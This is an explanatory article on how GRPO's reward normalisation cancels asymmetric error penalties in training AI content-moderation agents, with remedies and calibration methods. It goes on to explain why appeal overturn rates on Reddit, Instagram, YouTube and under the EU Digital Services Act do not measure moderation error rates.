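A developer can write sensible penalties for wrongful removals and missed violations into the reward and still get an agent that acts as if both errors were equally bad. This happens because GRPO, the algorithm behind many current moderation models, rescales the rewards for each post before the model learns from them.

### How GRPO uses a reward

GRPO compares each of its G answers to a post with the others by computing an advantage:

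advantage = (reward − group mean) / (group standard deviation + ε),

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely, and the size of the advantage determines how strongly. The division keeps updates at a similar size whether rewards run from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100.

Suppose a platform scores correct verdicts at 0, wrongful removals at −1 and missed violations at −4, which sets the removal threshold at 0.2. The model answers eight times. Two answers remove the post and six leave it up. The advantages depend on the post's label:

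| | Violating: remove | Violating: leave up | Harmless: remove | Harmless: leave up |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Reward | 0 | −4 | −1 | 0 |
| After subtracting the mean | +3 | −1 | −0.75 | +0.25 |
| After dividing as well | +1.73 | −0.58 | −1.73 | +0.58 |

In the second row, the numbers for the violating post are four times as large as those for the harmless one, as the platform intended, but in the last row the two sets are the same size.

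This happens because a post has only one true label, so the verdicts on it can earn only two different rewards. Zuo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AdsWorldEngine*, a Microsoft paper on advertising in chatbots, work through the algebra. If k of the G answers earn the higher reward H and the rest earn the lower reward L, the standard deviation is

(H − L) · √(k(G − k)) / G.

Each answer's distance from the mean is also a multiple of H − L, so the gap cancels. The better answers get an advantage of √((G − k)/k) and the worse ones get −√(k/(G − k)), regardless of the values of H and L. Raising the penalty for a missed violation from 4 to 400 would leave the last row of the table unchanged.

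### From a threshold of 0.2 to one of 0.5

The cancellation matters most for posts that the agent cannot tell apart. Take a set of look-alike posts of which a share q are violating. The agent removes the violating and the harmless ones equally often, so on average its groups split the same way for both. The average push towards removal is then proportional to

- q·c_U − (1 − q)·c_O if the algorithm only subtracts the mean,
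- q − (1 − q) if it also divides by the standard deviation.

The first expression is positive when q exceeds the intended threshold, c_O / (c_O + c_U). The second is positive when q exceeds one half, regardless of the values of c_O and c_U.

For posts worded like the one selling a late father's hunting gear, q is 0.3. Subtracting only the mean gives 0.3 × 4 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.5, which pushes the agent towards removing them. Dividing as well changes the push to 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, so the agent learns to leave them up.

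The invented weights for five harms gave thresholds from 0.01 for child sexual abuse material to 0.67 for spam. Standard GRPO would train all five thresholds to 0.5. An image with a 30% chance of showing child sexual abuse would then stay up, with an expected loss of 60 units, compared with 1.4 for hiding it. The agent would still decide clear cases correctly, because a post that is 98% likely to break a rule is above both its chosen threshold and 0.5.

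The failure is easy to miss because the training log still records the intended penalties, and the average reward still rises as the agent gets better at clear cases. A developer can check for it by training two copies of the agent with very different ratios between the two penalties, such as 1 and 20. If both copies remove about the same share of doubtful posts, the ratio is not affecting what the agent learns.

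### What the division leaves intact

The cancellation is complete only when the reward depends on the verdict alone. Most moderation rewards also include points for format or reasoning, which vary from answer to answer. Suppose these points have a standard deviation of 0.5 within a group, unrelated to the verdict, and the answers are evenly split between removing and keeping the post. The division then shrinks the four-to-one cost ratio to about 1.4 to one, which gives a threshold of 0.42. If the agent removes such posts only 5% of the time, the threshold is 0.32. The effective threshold therefore drifts as the removal rate changes during training, and it also depends on how much the format and reasoning points vary.

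Extra reward components can also make a model favour one verdict. *SEVA* (2026) trains a model to check whether a source supports a claim. A "not attributable" verdict could earn additional credit for naming the type of error and proposing a fix, while an "attributable" verdict earned a single score. The trained model gave too many "not attributable" verdicts, with 35.9% false positives on one benchmark. The paper attributes this to the uneven reward and suggests, but does not test, normalising rewards separately for each label. A moderation reward that gives extra points for citing the right rule has the same structure, since only removals cite a rule.

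An agent with more than two actions keeps part of its weighting. In the earlier example, reducing a post's reach carries a penalty of 1.2 if the post is violating and 0.1 if it is harmless. Dividing all the rewards for one post by the same number preserves their proportions, so reducing the reach of a harmless post remains a tenth as bad as removing it. But the division still distorts the weighting between violating and harmless posts. Reducing reach was originally the best action when the probability that a post was violating was between about 0.03 and 0.43. When a group splits evenly among the three actions, the division moves that range to between 0.12 and 0.74.

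### Microsoft's advertising gate

The nearest published test comes from advertising. Zuo and colleagues trained a model for Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot, to decide whether a conversation is a suitable place for an ad. Showing an ad at the wrong moment annoys the user, which they consider worse than missing an opportunity. Their reward is:

| | Show an ad | Show no ad |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ad suitable | 1 | −1 |
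| Ad unsuitable | −2 | 1 |

Showing an unwanted ad earns 1 − (−2) = 3 less reward than the correct choice, and missing an opportunity earns 1 − (−1) = 2 less, so the gate should show an ad when the probability that it is suitable exceeds 3/5, or 0.6. To preserve these differences, the team dropped the division from GRPO.

They began with 30,000 conversations labelled by people. GPT-5 wrote a rationale for each label, and a second check discarded about 3,000 examples, including ones whose rationale contradicted the label. The model learned from 24,000 of the remaining examples by imitation (supervised fine-tuning) and from 3,000 by reinforcement learning. The discarded examples may have included many doubtful conversations, which are the ones that a cost ratio affects. The paper reports results relative to GPT-5 with a written prompt:

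| | Recall | False-positive rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fine-tuning only | −17% | −75% | −4% |
| Fine-tuning, then cost-sensitive GRPO | 0% | −39% | +2.5% |

The final model shows 39% fewer unwanted ads than GPT-5 at the same recall. How much the altered algorithm contributed is unclear, because neither the main experiments nor the appendix compares it with standard GRPO. Reinforcement learning restored the lost recall but raised the false-positive rate to about 2.5 times that of the fine-tuned model. The fine-tuned gate was evidently too strict, and training towards a threshold of either 0.6 or 0.5 would have loosened it.

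Even a direct comparison might have found little difference between the two versions of GRPO. They should disagree only about conversations with a 50% to 60% chance of being suitable, and there may be few of those. A reward that penalizes one kind of error 10 or 20 times as heavily as the other would be a much better test.

Some moderation models are trained with equal penalties for wrongful removals and missed violations. *Xuanwu* (2026) describes an industrial moderation model trained with standard GRPO on an equally weighted sum of rewards for classification, format and reading text in images. It reports that GRPO raised recall on deliberately disguised content from 76.4% to 82.8%, but recall does not count wrongful removals. If the developers later raised the penalty for one kind of error, GRPO's division by the standard deviation of each group's rewards would remove much of the change.

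### Putting the weights back

The simplest remedy is to subtract each group's mean reward without dividing by the group's standard deviation. Researchers call this version Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right". Two other common algorithms, PPO and RLOO, also skip this division.

Dropping the division can slow learning on some posts. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that with right-or-wrong rewards, the size of GRPO's update for a prompt is proportional to the group's standard deviation, while Dr. GRPO's is proportional to its square. In a group of eight with one correct answer, GRPO's update is 66% as large as in an evenly split group, and Dr. GRPO's is 44%. In their simulated run, GRPO improved on the hardest prompts while Dr. GRPO stalled. The effect on average accuracy may still be small. A small model that Wang, Basu and colleagues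 (2026) trained on mathematics in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* averaged 34.24% with GRPO and 34.23% with Dr. GRPO.

Without the division, the scale of the penalties also matters. With the invented weights, the penalty is 200 units for a missed image of child sexual abuse and 0.5 for a missed spam post, so a few images could dominate an update. Dividing both penalties in a category by their sum fixes this without moving the threshold. The penalties for a wrongful removal and a missed violation then become 0.67 and 0.33 for spam, and 0.01 and 0.99 for child sexual abuse material.

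Dropping the division preserves accidental weights as well as chosen ones. *GSPR* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains a guard model by subtracting the mean reward without dividing. The model is rewarded partly for the right safe-or-unsafe label and partly for naming the right category of harm. A harmless item has no category to get wrong, so clearing it earns the full reward. If the two parts count equally and the model names the right category 60% of the time, flagging a violating item earns 0.8 on average. The threshold for flagging is then 1/1.8, or about 0.56, and without the division, training does not pull it back towards 0.5.

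A second remedy keeps the division and applies the weights afterwards, multiplying the advantages on violating posts by c_U and those on harmless posts by c_O. The average push is again proportional to q·c_U − (1 − q)·c_O, so the threshold is correct. Lopsided groups also keep the larger relative updates that standard GRPO gives them. This remedy requires a small change to the training code, because the division would cancel weights applied in the reward function.

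A developer who can't change the algorithm can change the sample instead. If a missed violation is four times as bad as a wrongful removal, showing violating posts four times as often as they occur has the same average effect on training as giving them four times the weight. But labelled violations are scarce, and repeating the same few posts lets the model memorise their labels without learning much about how to treat new posts that look similar.

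All three methods assume that violating posts are as common in the training set as on the platform. If they aren't, the weights also have to correct for the difference. For example, if half the training posts are violating but only 1% of the platform's posts are, an advantage on a harmless post should count about 25 times as much as one on a violating post, even though a missed violation is four times as bad as a wrongful removal.

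Weighting rewards by class is older than GRPO. Lin, Chen and Qi proposed it in 2019 for classifiers trained by reinforcement learning, with larger rewards and penalties on the rare class. In *DISCO Balances the Scales*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave more weight to subjects that were rare in a model's training data, and dropped the division so that it wouldn't cancel those weights. They found that weights that rose with the logarithm of rarity gave better average accuracy and more stable results than weights proportional to rarity. They were aiming for accuracy across subjects, so their formula shouldn't replace weights based on the harm of each error, but their results suggest that very large weights can make training erratic.

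### When every answer agrees

If all the answers in a group give the same verdict and differ in nothing else that earns reward, each answer's reward equals the group mean and its advantage is zero. The model then learns nothing from the group, even if every answer is wrong. No choice of weight changes this, because an advantage of zero multiplied by 200 is still zero.

If an agent removes a certain kind of post with probability x, the chance that G answers all agree is

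x^G + (1 − x)^G.

| Chance of removal | All 8 answers agree | All 64 answers agree |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 1% | about 0% |
| 5% | 66% | 4% |
| 1% | 92% | 53% |

Bay and Yearick estimate from recorded solution rates on a large set of mathematics problems that 44% of groups of eight would be unanimous.

Rare violations make this much worse, because the agent can stop removing posts before it has learned which ones to remove. Suppose one post in 1,000 is violating and the agent can't yet tell violating posts from harmless ones. Leaving everything up is then the best policy unless the threshold is below 0.001, and training pushes the agent towards that policy. Once the agent removes violating posts only 1% of the time, a group of eight sampled answers to a violating post has only an 8% chance of containing a removal to learn from. Finding one such group would take about 13,000 random posts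 and more than 100,000 sampled answers. A pretrained language model is partly protected because it recognises many violations from the start, but it may still fail to learn subtle or new kinds.

DAPO, another variant of GRPO, discards unanimous groups and samples more prompts to replace them. This saves computation, but it also discards the violations the agent always misses. Raising the share of violating posts in the training set helps more, provided the weights correct for the change. Using larger groups also helps more, as does first training the model on worked examples so that it sometimes removes the right posts.

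The moderation experiments by Liu and colleagues at Meta fit this account. Increasing the group size from 8 to 64 raised the performance score from 0.17 to 0.65 on one task, but only from 0.53 to 0.62 on another. The researchers attribute such gains to more reliable comparisons among answers, and they don't report how many groups were unanimous.

The team also sampled six answers for each of 677 training posts and kept only the 61 posts on which the answers disagreed. Training on those 61 gave an F1 of 0.88, against 0.87 for the full set and 0.79 for posts that the model always got right. The exact counts are uncertain because the reported sizes of the three subsets add up to 703, not 677. Still, the result suggests that most of the useful training came from the small number of posts on which the answers disagreed. A platform that filters data this way should check which class it is discarding.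 Posts that the model always gets wrong may include the violations it most needs to learn, and those need better examples or clearer policy text.

### Why verdicts become all or nothing

Liu and colleagues used standard GRPO but gave the two errors equal weight, so the division did not distort the ratio between the weights. They still had the problem described earlier, that nearly all scores were close to 0 or 1.

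Rewarding an agent for its verdicts pushes its removal probabilities toward 0 or 1, even when the training algorithm handles the reward correctly. With a threshold of 0.5, the best policy is to always remove a post that is at least 55% likely to be a violation, whether the likelihood is 55% or 99%. Sometimes leaving the 55% post up would lower the expected reward. A fully trained agent would therefore treat the two posts identically, and someone who later wanted a threshold of 0.9 could not use its verdicts to tell them apart.

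The results show this loss of variety. Before reinforcement learning, a single answer was right 72% of the time on one task, and at least half of 32 answers were right on 77% of posts. Afterwards, the figures were 82% and 83%. The agent had become more accurate, but its repeated answers had become more alike, so disagreement among them was less informative about doubtful posts.

The written reasoning can hide doubt too, especially when an accuracy-only reward has shortened it. Wang and colleagues suggest this may be partly because GRPO gives a lucky guess the same advantage as a careful argument that reaches the same verdict. With only two possible verdicts, guesses are often right. In a group of 16 answers, a correct answer gets an advantage of 3.9 if it is the only correct one, and 1 if half the group is correct. Fine-tuning the model on examples first kept the explanations orderly, but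 Liu and colleagues found that the model then more often wrote plausible arguments for its label that the policy did not support. When the reasoning argues for only one verdict, the final "true" or "false" follows almost automatically.

As described earlier, averaging over several chains of reasoning or asking factual questions before the final verdict recovers some of the lost information. Asking factual questions greatly increased recall and raised the area under the precision–recall curve from 0.77 to 0.89. This area summarises how well the scores rank posts across all thresholds. However, the reward still gave the model no incentive to express uncertainty.

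### Rewarding an honest probability

A different reward can make the probability itself the thing that training improves. The model states a probability p that the post is violating, and the reward is

−(p − y)²,

where y is 1 for a violating post and 0 for a harmless one. This is the negative of the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts. For look-alike posts of which 30% are violating, stating 0.3 earns −0.21 on average, stating 0.5 earns −0.25 and stating 0 earns −0.30. Scores that are best on average when the stated probability is the true one are called proper scoring rules.

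Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add this idea to the usual reward for correct answers. Their model gives an answer and its confidence c that the answer is right, and earns

correct − (c − correct)²,

where "correct" is 1 or 0. If an answer has a probability a of being right and the model reports that honestly, its expected reward is a − a(1 − a) = a². This is highest for the answer most likely to be right, so the model gains nothing by choosing a worse answer that it can be more certain about.

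Some other scoring rules can reward a deliberately wrong answer more than a sincere attempt. With the logarithmic score, an answer that is 50% likely to be right earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero earns 0. This isn't a danger when the agent only has to choose between "violating" and "harmless", because if one verdict is certainly wrong, the other is certainly right. It could become a danger if the agent also has to name the rule, because it could name an absurd one and state zero confidence.

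The method worked well on the tasks it was built for. Damani and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model on 20,000 questions, some with key evidence removed. With the ordinary reward, the model's stated confidence differed from its actual accuracy by 37 percentage points on average. The combined reward reduced this gap to 3 points, with almost the same accuracy (62.1% against 63.0%). A separate classifier that judged the ordinary model's answers had a gap of 7 points, but it required running two large models. On unfamiliar kinds of question, the gap was 21 points with the combined reward, compared with 46 with the ordinary reward. A platform that adds a new rule should therefore recheck its agent's probabilities on posts under that rule before relying on them.

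*From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) compares a Brier reward with one based on entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is, again on general-knowledge questions. These papers don't test whether either method works as well on moderation, where experts often disagree about the label.

### The division distorts probabilities too

GRPO's division also distorts rewards based on scoring rules. Suppose 70% of some look-alike posts are violating, and that half the model's answers are 0.7 and half are 0.9. The answer 0.9 earns 0.08 more than 0.7 on a violating post and 0.32 less on a harmless one. On average, 0.7 is better, because 0.7 × 0.08 − 0.3 × 0.32 = −0.04. But each group contains only two reward values, so the division makes the gain and the loss the same size. The average is then proportional to 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, which pushes the model towards 0.9.

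*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) tested this by training a minimal model on 20 categories of question, each with its own true rate of "yes" answers. The model had to output that rate, and its reward was a logarithmic score. With standard GRPO, it learned to output the lowest available probability (1%) for every category with a true rate below 50%, and the highest (99%) for every category above it. Its average calibration error was 24 percentage points. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, the error was 0.2 points.

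They then trained a four-billion-parameter language model to predict the outcomes of gene experiments. The calibration error was 29 points with the division and about 4 without it. In both tests, the two versions had nearly the same accuracy at a threshold of 0.5, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem. For a moderation platform with a threshold of 0.2, the model trained with the division would be useless on every category with a true rate between 20% and 50%, because it would predict 1% for all of them.

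*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended the analysis to questions with more than two outcomes. It proved that, in large groups, the division trains the model towards distorted probabilities, in which each outcome's true probability is divided by how much the rewards vary when that outcome occurs. In tests on forecasting real events, the division worsened the forecasts under both the Brier and the logarithmic score but did not significantly change how often the top choice was right. Unlike the advertising study, these experiments compare the two versions of GRPO while holding the rest of the training fixed. They are the best evidence that the division changes behaviour in practice, although the models were making forecasts and not removing posts.

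### Pricing the verdict or training a score

A developer who drops the division, or corrects for it, can still either build the chosen error weights into the reward or train the agent to estimate the probability of a violation and apply a threshold to it later. The probability is more useful for most platforms because it lets them revise the weights, set a threshold for each action, refer doubtful posts to reviewers and correct for a changed class mix without retraining. These adjustments are difficult with an agent that has learned only to say "remove" or "leave up".

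Penalizing wrongful removals and missed violations directly in the reward for the verdict makes more sense when the penalties are stable and the agent must act without a separate decision step. It also suits an agent that takes several actions in sequence, such as looking up an account's history before deciding, if the designers can score the final outcome but can't easily define one probability that determines every step.

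Very low removal thresholds are a harder case. Under the Brier score, a model that states 1% when the truth is 3% loses only 0.0004, the same as if it states 52% when the truth is 50%. If the threshold for child sexual abuse material is 0.01, the first error could decide whether an image stays up, while the second would make no difference. The logarithmic score penalises the first error about 16 times as heavily as the second, so it rewards precision more strongly at the low probabilities where such a platform needs it. However, a single wrong label can bring a very large penalty. If the model correctly gives a harmless post a 0.1% chance of being violating but the post is labelled "violating", the model loses 6.9 points, compared with just under 1 under the Brier score. A floor on the stated probability limits this loss, but the floor has to be well below the removal threshold.

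Training the verdict directly, with a penalty for each type of error, avoids the need for such fine distinctions. If the penalty is 200 units for a missed violation and 2 for a wrongful removal, an image with a 3% chance of being violating has an expected penalty of 6 units if left up and 1.94 if hidden, so the reward strongly favours hiding it. For a category like this, where the platform would hide almost anything suspicious and is unlikely to change its mind, this approach may be safer than relying on the model to tell 1% from 3%.

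## Why the share of appeals upheld is not the error rate

A platform that lets an agent make live moderation decisions needs to know how many of them are wrong. Appeals are an easy source of evidence, since users know what they posted, have a reason to complain about mistakes, and get a ruling from a reviewer. Platforms and regulators publish an overturn rate, the share of appealed decisions that reviewers reverse. This rate can be far higher or lower than the share of removals that were wrong, because it depends on who appeals and how reviewers treat those appeals as well as on the agent's accuracy.

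### From removal to reversal

Suppose the agent removes the post about the late father's hunting gear, even though the seller has a rifle case but no rifle. The mistake is counted as an upheld appeal only if the seller learns of the removal, appeals and wins.

Some users never get a clear notice. *AppealMod* (Atreja, Im and colleagues, 2023) studied appeals against bans on Reddit, where volunteers moderate each community. In the pilot, a software bug had left the reason out of 4 of 88 ban messages. Of the 34 users who finished the appeal process, 11 said they didn't know why they had been banned. Instagram users have to check a section of the settings called Account Status to find out whether the platform has reduced their reach. *'Sexy jail' and performative transparency* (Are, 2026) surveyed 100 people who post pole-dancing videos on Instagram, and some had struggled to find that section.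 One said that the appeal button became available only about five days after a flag appeared.

The seller then has to think an appeal is worth the trouble. Someone who has already sold the rifle case elsewhere may not.

Even if the seller appeals, the reviewer can be wrong. In October 2026, YouTube took down musician Samantha Shokin's recording of a 19th-century Bulgarian folk song after a company that makes AI-generated videos claimed to own it. According to Novaknown's *YouTube Pulled a Musician's Song on an AI Content Mill's Automated Claim* (2026), YouTube rejected both of her appeals, and the company dropped its claim within minutes of an email from a reporter. In appeal statistics, her case would appear as two failed appeals, and so as evidence that the takedown was right.

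Appeals and mistakes don't always match one to one, either. Several of Are's respondents said that Instagram kept flagging videos it had already cleared, so one misjudged video could produce several successful appeals. Are's contacts at Meta said that an appeal over one post prompts a review of the whole account, in which case one appeal could reverse several decisions.

### The overturn rate as a formula

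Let e be the share of removals that are wrong. Let a_w be the share of wrongly removed users who appeal, and a_r the share of rightly removed users who do. Reviewers make mistakes too, so let k be the share of wrong removals that they keep in place on appeal, and g the share of correct removals that they reverse. Then

overturn rate = [e·a_w·(1 − k) + (1 − e)·a_r·g] / [e·a_w + (1 − e)·a_r].

The denominator counts everyone who appeals, and the numerator everyone who wins. Suppose 10% of removals are wrong, 20% of wronged users appeal, and 2% of the others do. The table compares a perfect reviewer with one who keeps 30% of wrong removals in place and reverses 10% of correct ones:

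| | Wrong removals | Correct removals | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Removals | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| Appeals | 200 | 180 | 380 |
| Reversed by a perfect reviewer | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Reversed by a fallible reviewer | 140 | 18 | 158 |

With the perfect reviewer, the overturn rate is 200/380, or about 53%, and overturned removals make up 2% of all removals. Neither figure is close to the true error share of 10%. With the fallible reviewer, the two figures fall to 42% and 1.6%, and 18 of the 158 reversals put violating posts back up.

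For a perfect reviewer, the relationship is simpler in odds:

odds of reversal = e / (1 − e) × a_w / a_r.

The overturn rate therefore equals the error share only if wronged users appeal at the same rate as other users whose content was removed. In this example they are ten times as likely to appeal, so the odds that a removal was wrong rise from 1 to 9 among all removals to 10 to 9 among appealed ones, or about 53%. The overturn rate would be about the same if 1% of removals were wrong and wronged users were 110 times as likely to appeal, or if half of removals were wrong and wronged users were 1.1 times as likely to appeal.

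Appeals alone do little to narrow this range. Even if the reviewer never errs, the platform learns only that 200 removals were wrong and 180 were right. It knows nothing about the other 9,620, so the error share could be anywhere from 2% to 98.2%.

Trends are just as hard to interpret. Suppose the platform halves its errors, to 5% of removals, while news coverage doubles the share of wronged users who appeal, to 40%. Reviewers then reverse 200 of 390 appeals, or 51%, and overturned removals are still 2% of all removals, so neither figure shows much of the improvement. Suppose instead that the error rate stays at 10% and the platform makes appealing easier, so that 40% of wronged users and 10% of the others appeal. The overturn rate falls to 31%, while overturned removals double to 4% of all removals.

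Bad reviewing can also make an agent look accurate. If the reviewer is an AI model that makes many of the same mistakes as the agent and upholds 90% of its wrong removals, but never reverses a correct one, the overturn rate in the original example is about 5%.

### A longer form on Reddit

Atreja and colleagues ran an experiment that shows how much the appeal process itself can change the overturn rate. Between April and August 2022, 880 users appealed permanent bans from r/pics, a picture-sharing Reddit community with over 29 million members. The researchers randomly assigned 438 of them to the usual process, in which users reply to the ban message. The other 442 received an automated reply with a link to a form, and moderators saw each appeal only after the user had completed the form.

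The form asked users to state in their own words the rule that led to the ban, explain their behaviour, and say what they might do differently. They also had to pick which of five sample comments the community should allow. Those who finished typically took just under five minutes, but 311 of the 442 gave up.

| | Usual process | Longer form |
|---|---:|---:|
| Appeals submitted | 438 | 442 |
| Appeals moderators saw | 438 | 131 |
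| Appeals granted | 48 | 42 |
| Granted, as a share of appeals seen | 11% | 32% |
| Granted, as a share of appeals submitted | 11% | 10% |

The overturn rate among the appeals that moderators saw nearly tripled. Random assignment made the bans in the two groups equally sound on average, so the rise does not measure the quality of the bans. A team that introduced such a form for everyone and saw its overturn rate rise from 11% to 32% could easily conclude that its moderators had become careless. The form also gave moderators more information, which may have changed some of their decisions, but the number of appeals they granted barely changed. Most of the rise came from the friction, which greatly reduced the number of appeals in the denominator.

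The users who gave up were mostly those with weaker appeals. Before the experiment, the researchers had trained a simple model on 6,543 earlier appeals to predict from a user's first message whether moderators would grant the appeal. Users whose predicted chance of success was ten percentage points higher had 40% higher odds of completing the form. Only 5 of the 57 users whose first message was abusive completed it, compared with about a third of the rest.

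Some people with good cases may have given up too. The difference between 48 and 42 granted appeals is not statistically significant, but the 95% range runs from about 5.5 fewer granted per 100 submitted to 2.5 more. If the true effect were 5.5 fewer, half of the users who could have succeeded would have lost their chance to return because of the form.

A granted appeal in this experiment often didn't mean the ban was a mistake. Moderators told the researchers that they were more likely to readmit people who apologised, explained themselves and showed that they knew the rules. One said after the experiment that it was enough for users to understand the guidelines and promise to follow them. Some reversals corrected errors, as when a moderator had missed a joke, but the study doesn't separate these from forgiveness. The 11% and 32% are therefore the shares of appeals that moderators granted,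 and the share of appellants they had wrongly banned could be much lower.

Forgiveness raises g in the formula, because moderators reinstate users who broke a rule. A preference for apologies may also raise k. Someone who broke no rule has nothing to apologise for, and the moderators said they were less likely to grant appeals from users who didn't accept their mistake. Appeals against a post's removal leave less room for forgiveness, because the reviewer is judging the post and not the author's future conduct.

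### Who appeals and who doesn't

People who have more to lose are more likely to appeal. One of Are's respondents appeals only over videos she really wants on her profile and deletes the others, so a reviewer never sees any mistakes Instagram made about them. Having an account suspended does more damage than losing a single video. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that reviews platforms' decisions for people in the EU, began accepting disputes over suspended accounts in June 2025, and they quickly became its largest category, according to its *Transparency Report* for April 2025 to March 2026. Atreja and colleagues likewise expect that more people would complete a long form to get back into a Facebook group, which banned members can't see at all, than to get back into a Reddit community, which they can still read.

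Users also need to know that they can appeal and how to do it. Appeals Centre Europe complains that platforms do too little to tell people that independent dispute bodies exist. It received only eight eligible disputes about Pinterest in about seven months, though Pinterest also has fewer users than the other platforms the Centre covers.

Even people who find the appeal form may not know what to write. In *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants*, Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios compared different forms of appeal in a large online experiment. According to a summary by Atreja and colleagues, participants who could explain themselves defended their behaviour, added context or questioned the policy, and many asked for a human to review the case. No form of appeal made the process seem fairer than another. The scenarios were hypothetical and no appeal could succeed, so the experiment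 is better evidence of how people argue than of who would appeal.

What users write in their appeals can also affect the outcome. TSPA's *User Appeals*, a guide from the Trust & Safety Professional Association, notes that free-text fields can help reviewers reach the right decision but may also contain false or misleading claims. A persuasive user who broke the rules could therefore win an appeal that an innocent but less articulate user would lose.

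Language is a plausible barrier to appealing, though the evidence is thin. The form on r/pics was in English, and Atreja and colleagues suspect it put off some people whose first language isn't English, but they had no data on users' backgrounds. People who bring a dispute to Appeals Centre Europe must fill in its form in one of seven languages, even though the disputed post can be in most languages spoken in the EU. Yet Lithuania, Cyprus and Slovakia, whose main languages are not among the seven, are all in its top five for disputes per head. An active campaign group can probably outweigh the barrier, as one of the Centre's most active users is a Slovak association.

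Trust in the appeals process may matter most of all. In Are's survey, 72 of the 100 respondents said that being able to appeal had not improved their experience of Instagram, 22 said maybe and 6 said it had. They described waits of weeks, appeals that left no record, and videos that Instagram flagged again after clearing them. Some had paid for a Meta subscription hoping for better support but did not get it, and users who spoke to the BBC about account bans had the same complaint. *‘Dysfunctional’ appeals and failures of algorithmic justice in Instagram and TikTok* (Are, 2024), an earlier study based on interviews with creators who had lost content or accounts, found that transgender people and sex workers faced particular barriers to getting accounts back.

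These are small samples of people with reason to be unhappy. The earlier study had 12 interviewees, and the 100 survey respondents came largely from Are's own Instagram network. Most of them still appealed, often repeatedly, so distrust doesn't always stop people from appealing. None of these studies measures a_w and a_r, which would require expert verdicts on a sample of removals and a record of which users appealed.

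Differences in who appeals can still make it hard to see whether a platform treats groups unequally. Suppose a platform wrongly removes 1,000 posts from each of two groups, and users appeal 20% of those removals in the first group but only 5% in the second. A perfect reviewer would find 200 mistakes against the first group and 50 against the second. A platform that relied on these counts would focus on reducing mistakes against the first group, although it wrongly removed just as many posts from the second.

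### Few disputes, many successes on YouTube

YouTube's Content ID system automatically compares uploads with material that rights holders have registered. When it finds a match, it places a claim on the upload, and the rights holder usually chooses to collect the advertising revenue instead of blocking the video. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025* reports that uploaders disputed 12.8 million of that year's claims, or 0.51%, and won 67% of the disputes.

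Neither the 0.51% nor the 67% is the share of claims that were wrong, though a defender of the system could cite the first and a critic the second. Uploaders won about 8.7 million disputes, or 0.35% of all claims. Those disputes would account for about a third of the wrong claims if 1% of all claims were wrong, but only about 7% if 5% were.

Even the 8.7 million disputes that uploaders won are not all confirmed errors, because the claimant, rather than YouTube, judges disputes at this stage. Claimants have 30 days to respond before the claim expires, according to YouTube's *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools*. Google's *Highlights from the YouTube Copyright Transparency Report*, which covers the second half of 2023, attributes uploaders' wins to claimants who released the claim or didn't respond in time. Some presumably saw that they were wrong, while others may have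 decided that a little-watched video wasn't worth the effort. Uploaders' losses are no more reliable as evidence that the claims were valid, since a claimant can uphold a bad claim.

Uploaders who lose the first round can appeal, and those who did so in 2025 won 75% of the time. The uploaders who persist probably have the strongest cases, so each extra stage can have a higher overturn rate than the last even if no claim has become weaker and every decision was reasonable.

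Uploaders challenged 9.9% of the removals that rights holders requested through YouTube's public web form, about 19 times the rate for Content ID claims. One likely reason is that uploaders lose the video in a removal, whereas more than 90% of Content ID claims leave it up and only redirect the money. But false requests are also more common on the web form, where YouTube's reviewers judged more than 6% of requests to be likely false claims of ownership. We can't tell from the dispute rates alone how much of the gap comes from higher stakes and how much from worse claims.

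Researchers can test Content ID without waiting for anyone to complain. For *Out of Tune?*, Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert uploaded several thousand videos in private mode and compared Content ID's response with the copyright status of the music. They report over-enforcement and under-enforcement rates of 45% each, with most of the over-enforcement due to people claiming music they don't own. The researchers chose the videos, so these rates don't show what share of the 2.5 billion real claims was wrong. That share would depend on how often ordinary users upload similar videos. But the test shows that Content ID can make frequent mistakes on some kinds of music, even though uploaders dispute only one claim in 200.

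### What the European totals measure

The EU's Digital Services Act lets users appeal a platform's decision through the platform's own system. The European Commission reported in February 2026 that users had appealed 165 million decisions in the two years since the law took effect, and platforms had reversed almost 50 million of them, or 30%.

The 30% would be the platforms' error rate only if appealed decisions were a fair sample of all decisions and every reversal corrected a mistake. Appealed decisions are a small minority of the billions that platforms make each year. If most of the reversals corrected real mistakes, platforms made at least tens of millions of mistakes. The actual number could be higher, because the number of reversals leaves out people who were wronged and didn't appeal.

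The total also combines platforms with different users and appeal systems. Automattic reports that its blogging platform Tumblr approved 3,488 appeals from EU users about their own content or accounts in the second half of 2025 and rejected 3,935, an overturn rate of 47%. Including 865 duplicate appeals lowers the rate to 42%. Tumblr's rate may be above the 30% average because fewer rule-breakers appeal there, even if its moderation is no worse than average.

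Users who want an independent opinion can go to an out-of-court dispute body such as Appeals Centre Europe. According to the Commission, these bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed in the first half of 2025 on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. Many of these users have already lost an appeal to the platform, so their cases are even less typical than those in the 165 million.

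### Reviewed decisions and default decisions

Appeals Centre Europe made 10,285 decisions in the year to March 2026, but it examined the content in fewer than 3,000 of them:

| Decision | Number |
|---|---:|
| Reviewed the content and overturned the platform | 1,714 |
| Reviewed the content and upheld the platform | 1,193 |
| Default decision for the user, without seeing the content | 7,378 |

When a platform doesn't supply the disputed content within 30 days, the Centre may decide for the user by default. These default decisions result from the platform's failure to cooperate, so they aren't evidence of whether the original moderation was right. Of the 2,907 platform decisions the Centre reviewed, it overturned 1,714, or 59%. Counting the default decisions as overturned would raise the rate to 88%.

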